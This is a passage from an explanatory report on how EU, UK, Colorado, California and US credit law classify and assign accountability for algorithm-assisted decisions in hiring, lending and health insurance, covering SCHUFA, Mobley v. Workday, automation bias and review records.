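In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in Case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

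The court was worried that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then have no duties under Article 22, while the lender would have duties but not the information needed to explain the score. The ruling closes that gap by placing the decision earlier in the process, so an employee who handles the file afterwards may be too late to make the decision a human one.

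The ruling doesn't define "strongly" as a percentage. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants looks very similar, and one that refuses 60 probably does not. The refusal rate also can't show whether the bank's loan officers followed the score or read the file and reacted to the same missed payments that lowered the score.

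Some cases are clear without the SCHUFA ruling. At the German banks in HIIG's case study, front-desk staff explain red results to customers, but that does not make the refusals human decisions. The risk analysts' decisions on yellow cases are much closer to the kind that Article 22 does not cover.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help lenders most, because under the present wording a borrower can argue that automation is not necessary when a loan officer could do the job. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle how far a person can rely on a score before the decision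 counts as solely automated. A companion proposal to amend the EU's AI Act became law in July 2026, but it did not rewrite Article 22.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant, solely automated decisions, a business no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

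The ICO looks for a person with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision before it takes effect. It treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped them. Where the manager weighed up a successful candidate's answers, the decision had meaningful human involvement. The same manager can therefore make both kinds of decision using the same screen on the same morning. The employer cannot count the staff who helped to configure the score as human involvement, because they did that work before any of these candidates applied.

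A UK employer can either involve a person properly in every decision or automate decisions and apply the safeguards. Suppose 600 candidates score red. Reading each file for three minutes takes 30 hours. If the employer automates the rejections instead, and 30 candidates ask for a person to look again at 20 minutes each, the reviews take 10 hours. Not counting the time spent on notices, automating takes less time if fewer than 90 candidates ask. But nobody reads the other 570 files, so the fairness of this option depends heavily on whether the candidates who were wrongly rejected ask for a review.

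### How much the output influenced the decision

Colorado's SB 26-189 can apply even when a person has made the decision with care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 law that never took effect, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the state dropped, including a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments. The new law consists mainly of notice requirements and individual rights.

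The law covers software whose output is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor. Recommending, scoring and ranking can all qualify. The law blog Byte Back (2026) notes that this definition does not address the role of the person who uses the output.

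The state attorney general has the power to clarify the phrase. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is a trivial factor if | Its impact was only trifling or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | It can still count as material influence | It may be trivial, if they played a significantly larger role |

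Suppose a recruiter rejects someone mainly because of a poor interview, and the red score adds a little to the recruiter's doubts. Standard 1 would probably cover that decision, but Standard 2 probably would not. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips reads Standard 1 as likely to cover a recommendation that merely nudges the decision (*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*).

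The department's interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft also kept the presumption of material influence from both August versions, which applies if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome is consistent with it. The August text applied the same presumption when software used the output to screen what the decision-maker saw, so an employer could not avoid it by hiding candidates marked red from the recruiter.

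Under Standard 2 as published in August, a deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the authority and subject knowledge to decide. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft also recognises hard cut-offs that the deployer applied consistently. An employer that rejects every nurse without a current licence could cite that rule, even if its software had also scored a rejected nurse red.

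Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software, so the more accurate the software is, the more often careful reviewers will have to explain themselves. This describes the trigger fairly, but the rebuttal is meant for such reviewers. The deployer also has the files, notes and screen logs, whereas a rejected candidate cannot show what the recruiter read. The real burden is paperwork on decisions that were made properly, and recording a short reason at the time would keep it fairly light.

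The law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review. This exclusion may be hard to apply to language models. A summary that lists a candidate's previous jobs seems to fall outside the law. If the summary also includes the phrase "limited leadership potential", it contains an opinion, and the August draft counts opinions and characterisations among the outputs that can materially influence a decision.

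When the law does apply, the deployer must disclose that it uses such a system, which it can do through a prominent public notice. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that the person can then ask to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent commercially reasonable. A candidate could correct a mistyped licence number but not the red score, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The interim draft would at least let the candidate see the score, but Crenshaw wants that requirement removed, arguing that it exposes companies' models.

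The law partly or fully exempts many deployers. Insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt. Separate health insurance laws govern who may deny a patient care.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. Deployers normally get 60 days to fix any fixable problem before enforcement begins. The attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. In the letter accompanying the October draft, the department said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise binds no one, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first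 obligations.

A court case could delay enforcement further. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the challenge. On 27 April the court ordered Colorado not to enforce that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on a motion xAI was planning to file. That motion was due by 11 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Gibson's (2026) summary of *xAI v. Weiser* lists the lawsuit as ongoing on 1 June. EPIC notes that some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter because the new law removed many of the provisions the company had attacked. But the order also covers the new law, so Colorado may not be able to enforce it as soon as it takes effect.

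### What the reviewer was able to do

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use. They cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

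- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter in the ICO's example has the authority but does not do the analysis, so the red rejections count as automated. An employer could also fail by not providing the training. The bank employees in HIIG's study who did not know what kind of system they were using could hardly meet California's first condition, however long they spent on each file.

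Colorado sets similar requirements for the review that follows a rejection. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. A recruiter who only glances at the red score again would fail almost all of these requirements. The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the protection, because an employer that has already filled the post could argue that a full reconsideration is pointless, even though the candidate might still want the error corrected before applying again.

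The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many hiring and credit-scoring tools, rather than sorting decisions into human and automated ones. Under Article 14, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

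Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the two that matter. The provider controls the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and targets, which can also cause automation bias.

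Awareness of automation bias does not guarantee careful review. A recruiter who understands it can still only glance at 200 files flagged red because the shortlist is due at noon. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers warned about a biased AI still followed its recommendations as often as other reviewers followed those of a fair AI.

Enforcement is harder still, because someone would have to prove that automation bias had occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can identify the unbiased, correct outcome to compare with the actual one. A log showing that the recruiter spent four seconds on each red file is good evidence of rubber-stamping, which is what matters under the UK test. It does not prove automation bias, because a careful reader might have rejected the same people.

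An employer could measure the colour's influence by hiding it on a random half of the files. Suppose recruiters reject 90 per cent of red candidates when they can see the colour and 70 per cent when they cannot. Seeing the colour then accounts for about 20 of every 90 rejections, assuming it never helps a red candidate. But nobody can tell which 20, so any one of the 90 who complained could show only about a 22 per cent chance of having been rejected because of the colour. Even those 20 rejections might have been right, if the score picked up something the recruiters had missed. The experiment can show that the colour changes decisions, but proving bias would also require evidence of how good the rejected candidates were. Colorado's presumption avoids much of this difficulty because it requires no proof of bias and leaves the deployer to show that its reviewer decided independently.

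The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the duties cover systems already on the EU market by then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a scoring tool in 2026 and use it for years without these duties ever applying, as long as no one substantially modifies it.

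### The same recruiter under each law

All four laws that classify decisions give much the same result when the recruiter only glances at the red files, but the results differ once the recruiter starts to review them properly. The Colorado column uses Standard 2 and the presumption, which the final rules could still change.

| What the recruiter does | EU, Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
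|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at red files and rejects them all | Probably automated | Automated | Automated | Covered |
| Reads every file but can't put a red candidate through | Automated | Automated | Automated | Covered |
| Reads every file, understands the score, can put anyone through, and rejects 97% of red candidates | Unclear after SCHUFA | Human | Human | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
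| Does the same, but knows the job well and the scoring tool hardly at all | Unclear after SCHUFA | Probably human | Automated | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |

The third row is the hardest. In the UK and California, the recruiter's careful reading makes this a human decision, whatever the rejection rate. Under SCHUFA, a 97 per cent rejection rate could suggest that the recruiter draws strongly on the score. But there are two reasons to doubt that a court would extend the ruling this far. SCHUFA was a separate company producing scores for its customers, while an employer may run the hiring tool itself. The German court had also found that low scores led to refusals, rather than merely preceding them. An employer would be wise to keep evidence of what its recruiters read.

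As the last row shows, California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output. In Colorado, understanding the subject well enough to decide from the other evidence helps to rebut the presumption. An experienced recruiter who ignores the colour and reads the CV may therefore do better in Colorado than in California.

The rejected candidate's protections also vary, even where the answers agree. If the recruiter only glances at the recommendation, an EU employer needs one of the three exceptions, and consent is a doubtful one because a job applicant may feel unable to refuse. A UK employer can proceed if it provides the safeguards. In Colorado, the candidate gets an explanation and can ask for a review. In California, the candidate is entitled to notice and information, but perhaps not to an appeal. Businesses there must normally offer either an opt-out or a human appeal,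 but Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. After December 2027, the recruiter's glances could also be evidence that an employer's oversight falls short of the AI Act, if the Act covers its tool.

Letting software approve applications automatically while people handle the rejections works well in Colorado, because the explanation and the right to a review arise only after an adverse outcome. A lender that approves loans automatically there mainly has to give the advance notice. Article 22 and its UK replacement make no exception for favourable decisions, and an approved loan has legal effects. An EU lender would therefore need to show that automatic approval is necessary for the contract, or get the borrower's explicit consent, while a UK lender would have to provide the safeguards.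 Few borrowers are likely to contest a loan they asked for, though one who could never have afforded the repayments might.

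## Who answers when a reviewer follows the recommendation

Deciding that a rejection was a human decision doesn't settle who is accountable for it. Being accountable can mean having to explain the decision, take the blame for it, pay compensation, or fix whatever caused it. One party rarely does all four. A bank employee may have to explain a refusal they had no part in, and the bank may have to compensate a customer for an error that only its software supplier can correct.

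### One wrongful rejection

Suppose a qualified nurse applies for a job at a hospital. Her CV has an eleven-month gap from when she was having cancer treatment. The hospital's screening software was trained on the CVs of existing staff, few of whom had gaps. It rates her match as "low". A recruiter with 200 files to clear spends four seconds on hers and rejects her.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
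|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | The label and the CV, but not the reason for the label | This rejection |
| Recruiter's manager | The workload, and perhaps how often recruiters disagreed with the label | Targets, training and time per file |
| Hospital (deployer) | Who applied and who got an interview | Whether to use the software, and which files need a proper review |
| Vendor | How the model was built, but not whom the hospital hired | The model, for every customer |

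The recruiter could have saved this application but could not have stopped the software from marking down the next nurse with an employment gap. The vendor, which could have corrected the model, did not know about this nurse. If she asks for an explanation, the recruiter can truthfully tell her only that her match was low, which doesn't help her.

Compensation may not lead anyone to fix the model. Suppose 100 hospitals use the software, each wrongly rejects two such nurses a year, and one in 20 of those nurses wins €30,000. Each hospital pays an average of €3,000 a year, which is hardly worth a dispute with its supplier. Together the hospitals pay €300,000 a year, which could easily be more than the cost of fixing the model. The vendor would have a much stronger reason to fix it if it had to pay the compensation itself.

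### The moral crumple zone

Blame tends to fall on the last person to handle the file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology and its makers instead, even though the person may have had little control over the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut, and they later received much of the blame.

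The idea also applies to the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver bore some blame, having apparently been streaming a television show, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The idea fits office work less well. A wrongful rejection usually goes unnoticed, so often no one is blamed. Rejected applicants who do sue normally sue the employer. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western United States held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal laws on employment discrimination. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its staff. Patients who objected to UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm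 likewise sued the company rather than the employees who applied it.

So the clerk seldom pays compensation, but a manager can discipline someone or give them a poor appraisal without a court's permission. Green's warning that leaders can blame front-line staff therefore still applies. Vendors can also defend themselves in court by arguing that their customers' staff made every decision. Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, is relying on that argument in the leading American case.

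### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

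The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a public record of the case. Federal discrimination law applies to employers and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent, and liable in its own right, if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

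This does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the company that makes the spreadsheet software nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in choosing whom to hire. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

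The judge also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the design. It appeared that if the employer did not know and the vendor was not liable, nobody would be.

In the same ruling, the judge dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and the theory that it was an employment agency. The remaining federal claims were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. At this stage, a court assumes that the plausible facts in a complaint are true. The judge therefore decided that a vendor can be an agent, but did not decide whether Workday was one or whether its software discriminated.

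Mobley's run of rejections helped persuade the judge that the claim was plausible, but it is weak evidence on its own. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about 375 out of a million people who each sent 100 applications would get no offer through bad luck alone. The true number would be higher, because some people apply for jobs they have little chance of getting. A run like Mobley's is a good reason to investigate, but proving discrimination requires comparing groups of applicants.

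In May 2025 the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. The standard of proof was low, and the order's only direct effect was that people would receive a notice. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the evidence has been gathered.

Workday argued that nobody belonged in the group because the company does not recommend candidates. The judge pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, Mobley was making the broader claim that it took part in the decision. In July 2025 she extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

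According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period. Many employers use Workday to collect applications without switching on the AI features, so this is not the number of people an AI rejected.

On 22 June 2026 the judge let claims against Workday go ahead under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live outside California, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't first have to show that a particular employer broke the law.

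The ruling also allowed a disability claim that resembles the nurse's case to proceed. One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of illness. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's race claim and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in July to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class on the other claims too. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

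| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be an employer's agent under federal discrimination law? | Yes, according to this trial court |
| Was Workday an agent of the employers that rejected the plaintiffs? | Alleged, and Workday denies it |
| Did its software disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Alleged, with no finding either way |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claims dismissed, though the plaintiffs can ask to restore them if evidence emerges |
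| Can applicants sue together? | Provisionally for age, and undecided for the rest |

In its November filings, Workday disputes the link between its software and the rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company argues there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the 15,000 people. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

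The second argument is weaker than it sounds. People joined this case because employers kept rejecting them, so their applications would have failed almost everywhere whether or not the software made things worse. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through, both at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. That requires the ages of applicants in general, including successful ones.

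### The agency argument and the control objection

The July 2024 ruling depends on the meaning of "agent", which the federal statutes do not define. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, argues that judges should use the ordinary common-law meaning: an agent acts on another party's behalf and under that party's control, and both parties agree to this. An employer that subscribes to screening software and uploads its vacancies has agreed, and the vendor's software then screens applicants on the employer's behalf.

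Chang argues that the agency theory survives two changes in federal policy because it relies on the wording of the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. California regulations from October 2025 go further and expressly count a company as an agent when it does an employer's traditional work through an automated system.

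Control is the difficult part because an employer cannot inspect a secret model or set how it weighs a gap in a CV. The vendor therefore looks more like an independent contractor than an agent. Chang replies that the employer needs only a right of control, even one it never uses. Employers can switch features off, change settings, check the results, override individual recommendations or end the contract.

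Some of these powers are weak evidence of agency. A restaurant can end its contract with a laundry, but that doesn't make the laundry its agent. The power to override individual recommendations is stronger evidence because it concerns the delegated task itself. But if an employer's recruiters never use that power, the employer's control is rather theoretical.

The judge distinguished Workday from the supervisors in *Miller* partly because its customers did not seem to control it tightly. If they had, suing the customers would have been enough. But the lack of control that makes vendor liability useful also makes it harder to call Workday an agent. The judge relied mainly on what employers had delegated, and an appeal court might want more on control.

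Software that only makes recommendations is harder to classify than software that rejects people by itself. Under Chang's test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. Chang adds that a recruiter's formal final say should not protect the vendor of a tool that predictably steers a protected group towards rejection.

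This makes the vendor's liability depend on how its customers' staff behave. If two hospitals used identical software, the vendor might be an agent of the one with careless recruiters but not of the other. Workday therefore argues that a court could judge agency only job by job. When the judge approved the age group in 2025, she thought the central question was whether the software disadvantages people over 40, and that this question was the same however much weight each employer gave the software. She now has to decide whether that view still holds given the evidence.

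The test would at least give vendors a reason to care about human review. A vendor that risks liability when recruiters rubber-stamp its output might track how long recruiters spend on each file, or stop marketing its product as a way to avoid reading CVs.

An employer that runs a downloaded open-weight model without a vendor has nobody to share liability with. Chang argues that the model's publisher is not an agent in that case, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. Fellows (2026) warns in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that employers remain likely targets for lawsuits even when a vendor is involved. Fellows advises them to check what their contracts say about bias testing, audit rights and who covers the cost of a claim. Such a contract can shift that cost from one company to the other, but it will not lead to a corrected model unless it also requires the vendor to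 make the correction.

### Who holds the evidence

Neither the vendor nor the employers that use its software can easily show alone whether the software discriminates, because the vendor has the model and the employers have the applicants. In *Mobley*, a ruling on 29 May 2026 made it harder for the plaintiffs to combine evidence from both.

The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's bias testing and the data behind them. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, holding that attorney-client privilege protected the material. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data and that the testing was for legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests did not oblige it to disclose them.

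The plaintiffs also asked for data on the people who applied to Workday's customers. The judge refused this too, because under Workday's contract each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had already sent legal demands to some of those customers, and some had told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

Some of the data may not exist. In an earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the court accepted Workday's statement that it had no records of which groups people belonged to in the data used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it. It is sensible to leave age out of a hiring model, but age discrimination is very hard to prove or rule out if no record includes it.

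Following the privilege ruling, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under legal supervision, and other lawyers may do the same. This could encourage more testing, since companies need not fear that the results will end up in court. But customers and applicants then have only the company's word that the software passed. A deployer that wants more assurance should ask for the results before it signs the contract, or run its own tests.

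Workday had to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce. It uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could show what it knew about possible disparities.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, rejected job applicants often get no explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The lender has this duty no matter who built the model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex to explain.

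A specific reason for a rejection lets an applicant correct a mistaken record or work out what to change before applying again. It also commits the lender to an explanation that others can check.

With a points-based scorecard, finding the reasons for a rejection is mostly subtraction. Regulation B's official commentary accepts more than one method, including comparing the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants.

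| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Debts compared with income | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 35 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 25 points for repayment history when compared with people who just passed, but 15 points for length of credit history when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. The first is probably more useful because it shows what separates the applicant from a successful one. Complex models make the problem worse because the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

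The reasons for a refusal depend on whether a person reviewed the file. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons have to come from the score. If the score fell in an unclear middle band and a person then assessed and refused the file, the commentary says the reasons must come from both. A US lender that used analysts as the German banks do for yellow cases would therefore need to record each analyst's reasons, though an analyst who only repeated the score would have none to add.

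Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, even as the federal government retreats from other rules on credit discrimination. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Neither step changed the duty to give reasons, which Congress wrote into the Act itself. But each letter explains only one refusal. If a hundred applicants received accurate letters citing short credit histories, none of them could learn from their letter that the lender was refusing one group far more often than another.

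In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants are suing a hiring-software vendor under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them. Chang suggests that their lawyers chose this law because it would be harder to call Eightfold an agent when its software makes recommendations to recruiters and does not reject anyone by itself.

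### Blame for agreeing and for overriding

Reviewers who expect more blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation than for wrongly following it have a reason to follow it. The best evidence that people assign blame this way comes from medicine, where a professional can be personally liable.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not improve their view of the doctor in the same way.

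In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent held the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with about 50 per cent if the AI had also missed it and about 56 per cent if no AI was involved. Disagreement with the AI therefore raised perceived liability much more than agreement lowered it. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made that increase smaller.

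The percentages would not apply in an office. Participants read a short description of a badly harmed patient, without deliberating as a jury would. A loan officer will seldom face a jury, and a manager may know how often the system is wrong. But the pattern probably would apply, because a loan officer who approves an application marked "reject" has ignored a warning, as the radiologist did.

A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a wrong override brings 73 units of blame and wrongly agreeing brings 50. If the system says "reject" and *p* is the chance that approving the applicant would be a mistake, then overriding is the safer choice for the reviewer only if:

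73*p* < 50(1 − *p*)

This means that *p* must be below about 41 per cent. A reviewer who thinks the system is as likely to be wrong as right will agree with it, and will override it only when at least 59 per cent sure that it is wrong.

That assumes someone discovers every mistake. If only one wrongful rejection in ten is discovered, the expected blame for wrongly agreeing falls from 50 to 5. The reviewer then needs to be about 94 per cent sure before approving an applicant whom the system recommends rejecting.

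When the system recommends approval, the same fear of blame can make reviewers less willing to agree, because defaults come to light and most wrongful refusals don't. With the same figures, a reviewer avoids blame by refusing anyone with more than about a 13 per cent chance of defaulting. Fear of blame also makes reviewers agree with rejections, and a strict manager can strengthen that effect, as happened in some of Poland's job centres.

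Managers can reduce this pressure by judging decisions on what the reviewer knew at the time, and by checking decisions that follow the recommendation as closely as those that override it. Checking a random 5 per cent of each kind would also uncover some wrongful rejections that nobody had complained about.

### What the record must hold

Such checks depend on a record made when the reviewer decided. Five items provide most of the information needed, and each is easy to save at the time but hard to reconstruct years later.

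| Item | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, with any score and rationale | Whether the system assessed this applicant, and what it advised |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the mistake |
| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |
| The reviewer's reason | Whether the reviewer considered anything beyond the recommendation |
| The system version, including its settings and cut-off | Which model needs fixing, and who else it may have affected |

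The first item would settle much of the dispute about who belongs in the *Mobley* age group. An employer that logged whether Candidate Skills Match was on, and which label each applicant received, could search its logs to see who belongs. With language models, the deployer should save the output itself, because the same model may give a different answer if it is run again on the same CV.

Reviewers do not always see everything in the file. In Microsoft's expense exercise, for example, the manager never sees the receipt. A record of the message sent to the manager would protect them from blame for missing a forged receipt and suggest that responsibility lies with whoever designed the workflow.

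A very short review time can reveal rubber-stamping, but a long one doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Recorded reasons don't prove it either if staff can pick "agree with assessment" from a menu. A short written reason that names a fact in the file is harder to produce without looking at the file.

Knowing the software version matters most for fixing the system. If the hospital discovers that its software marked the nurse down for the gap, it needs to know which other applicants the same version assessed. It also needs their ages and other group details, stored where neither recruiters nor the model can access them, to check whether the software mainly harmed one group.

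A deployer also has to keep all this long enough. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. The *Mobley* age group goes back to September 2020, so an employer that deleted its records after 25 months would by now have lost those for most of the period.

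## Appeals against rejections: evidence from US health insurance

A good record of a decision helps only if someone reopens the case. This rarely happens for rejected borrowers or job applicants, but US patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to cover their care (a denial), and some insurers must report the outcomes of these appeals. The most complete figures are for Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. About 33 million people had a Medicare Advantage plan in 2024.

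### From request to outside review

Suppose an 80-year-old member of one of these plans breaks her hip. After surgery, her doctor wants her to recover in a skilled nursing facility, so the hospital asks the insurer to approve the stay before she moves, which is called prior authorization. Once she is there, the insurer periodically checks whether she still needs the care. Insurers also review some bills after treatment.

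| Step | What happens | Must a clinician act? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor or facility asks the insurer to cover the care | Yes, a clinician orders the care |
| Screening | Staff or software compare the request with the coverage rules | Not for an approval |
| Denial | The insurer refuses some or all of the care | Yes, if the reason is medical |
| First appeal | The insurer reconsiders a refused authorization, or an outside organisation reviews a decision to end a stay | Yes, if the reason is medical |
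| Later appeals | Further outside review, then an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council | Not once the case reaches a judge |

This split of authority, in which software can approve on its own but people decide the rejections, is the one that looked best for loans and jobs. The central question in lawsuits against two large insurers, UnitedHealth and Cigna, is whether people really make those decisions.

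### nH Predict

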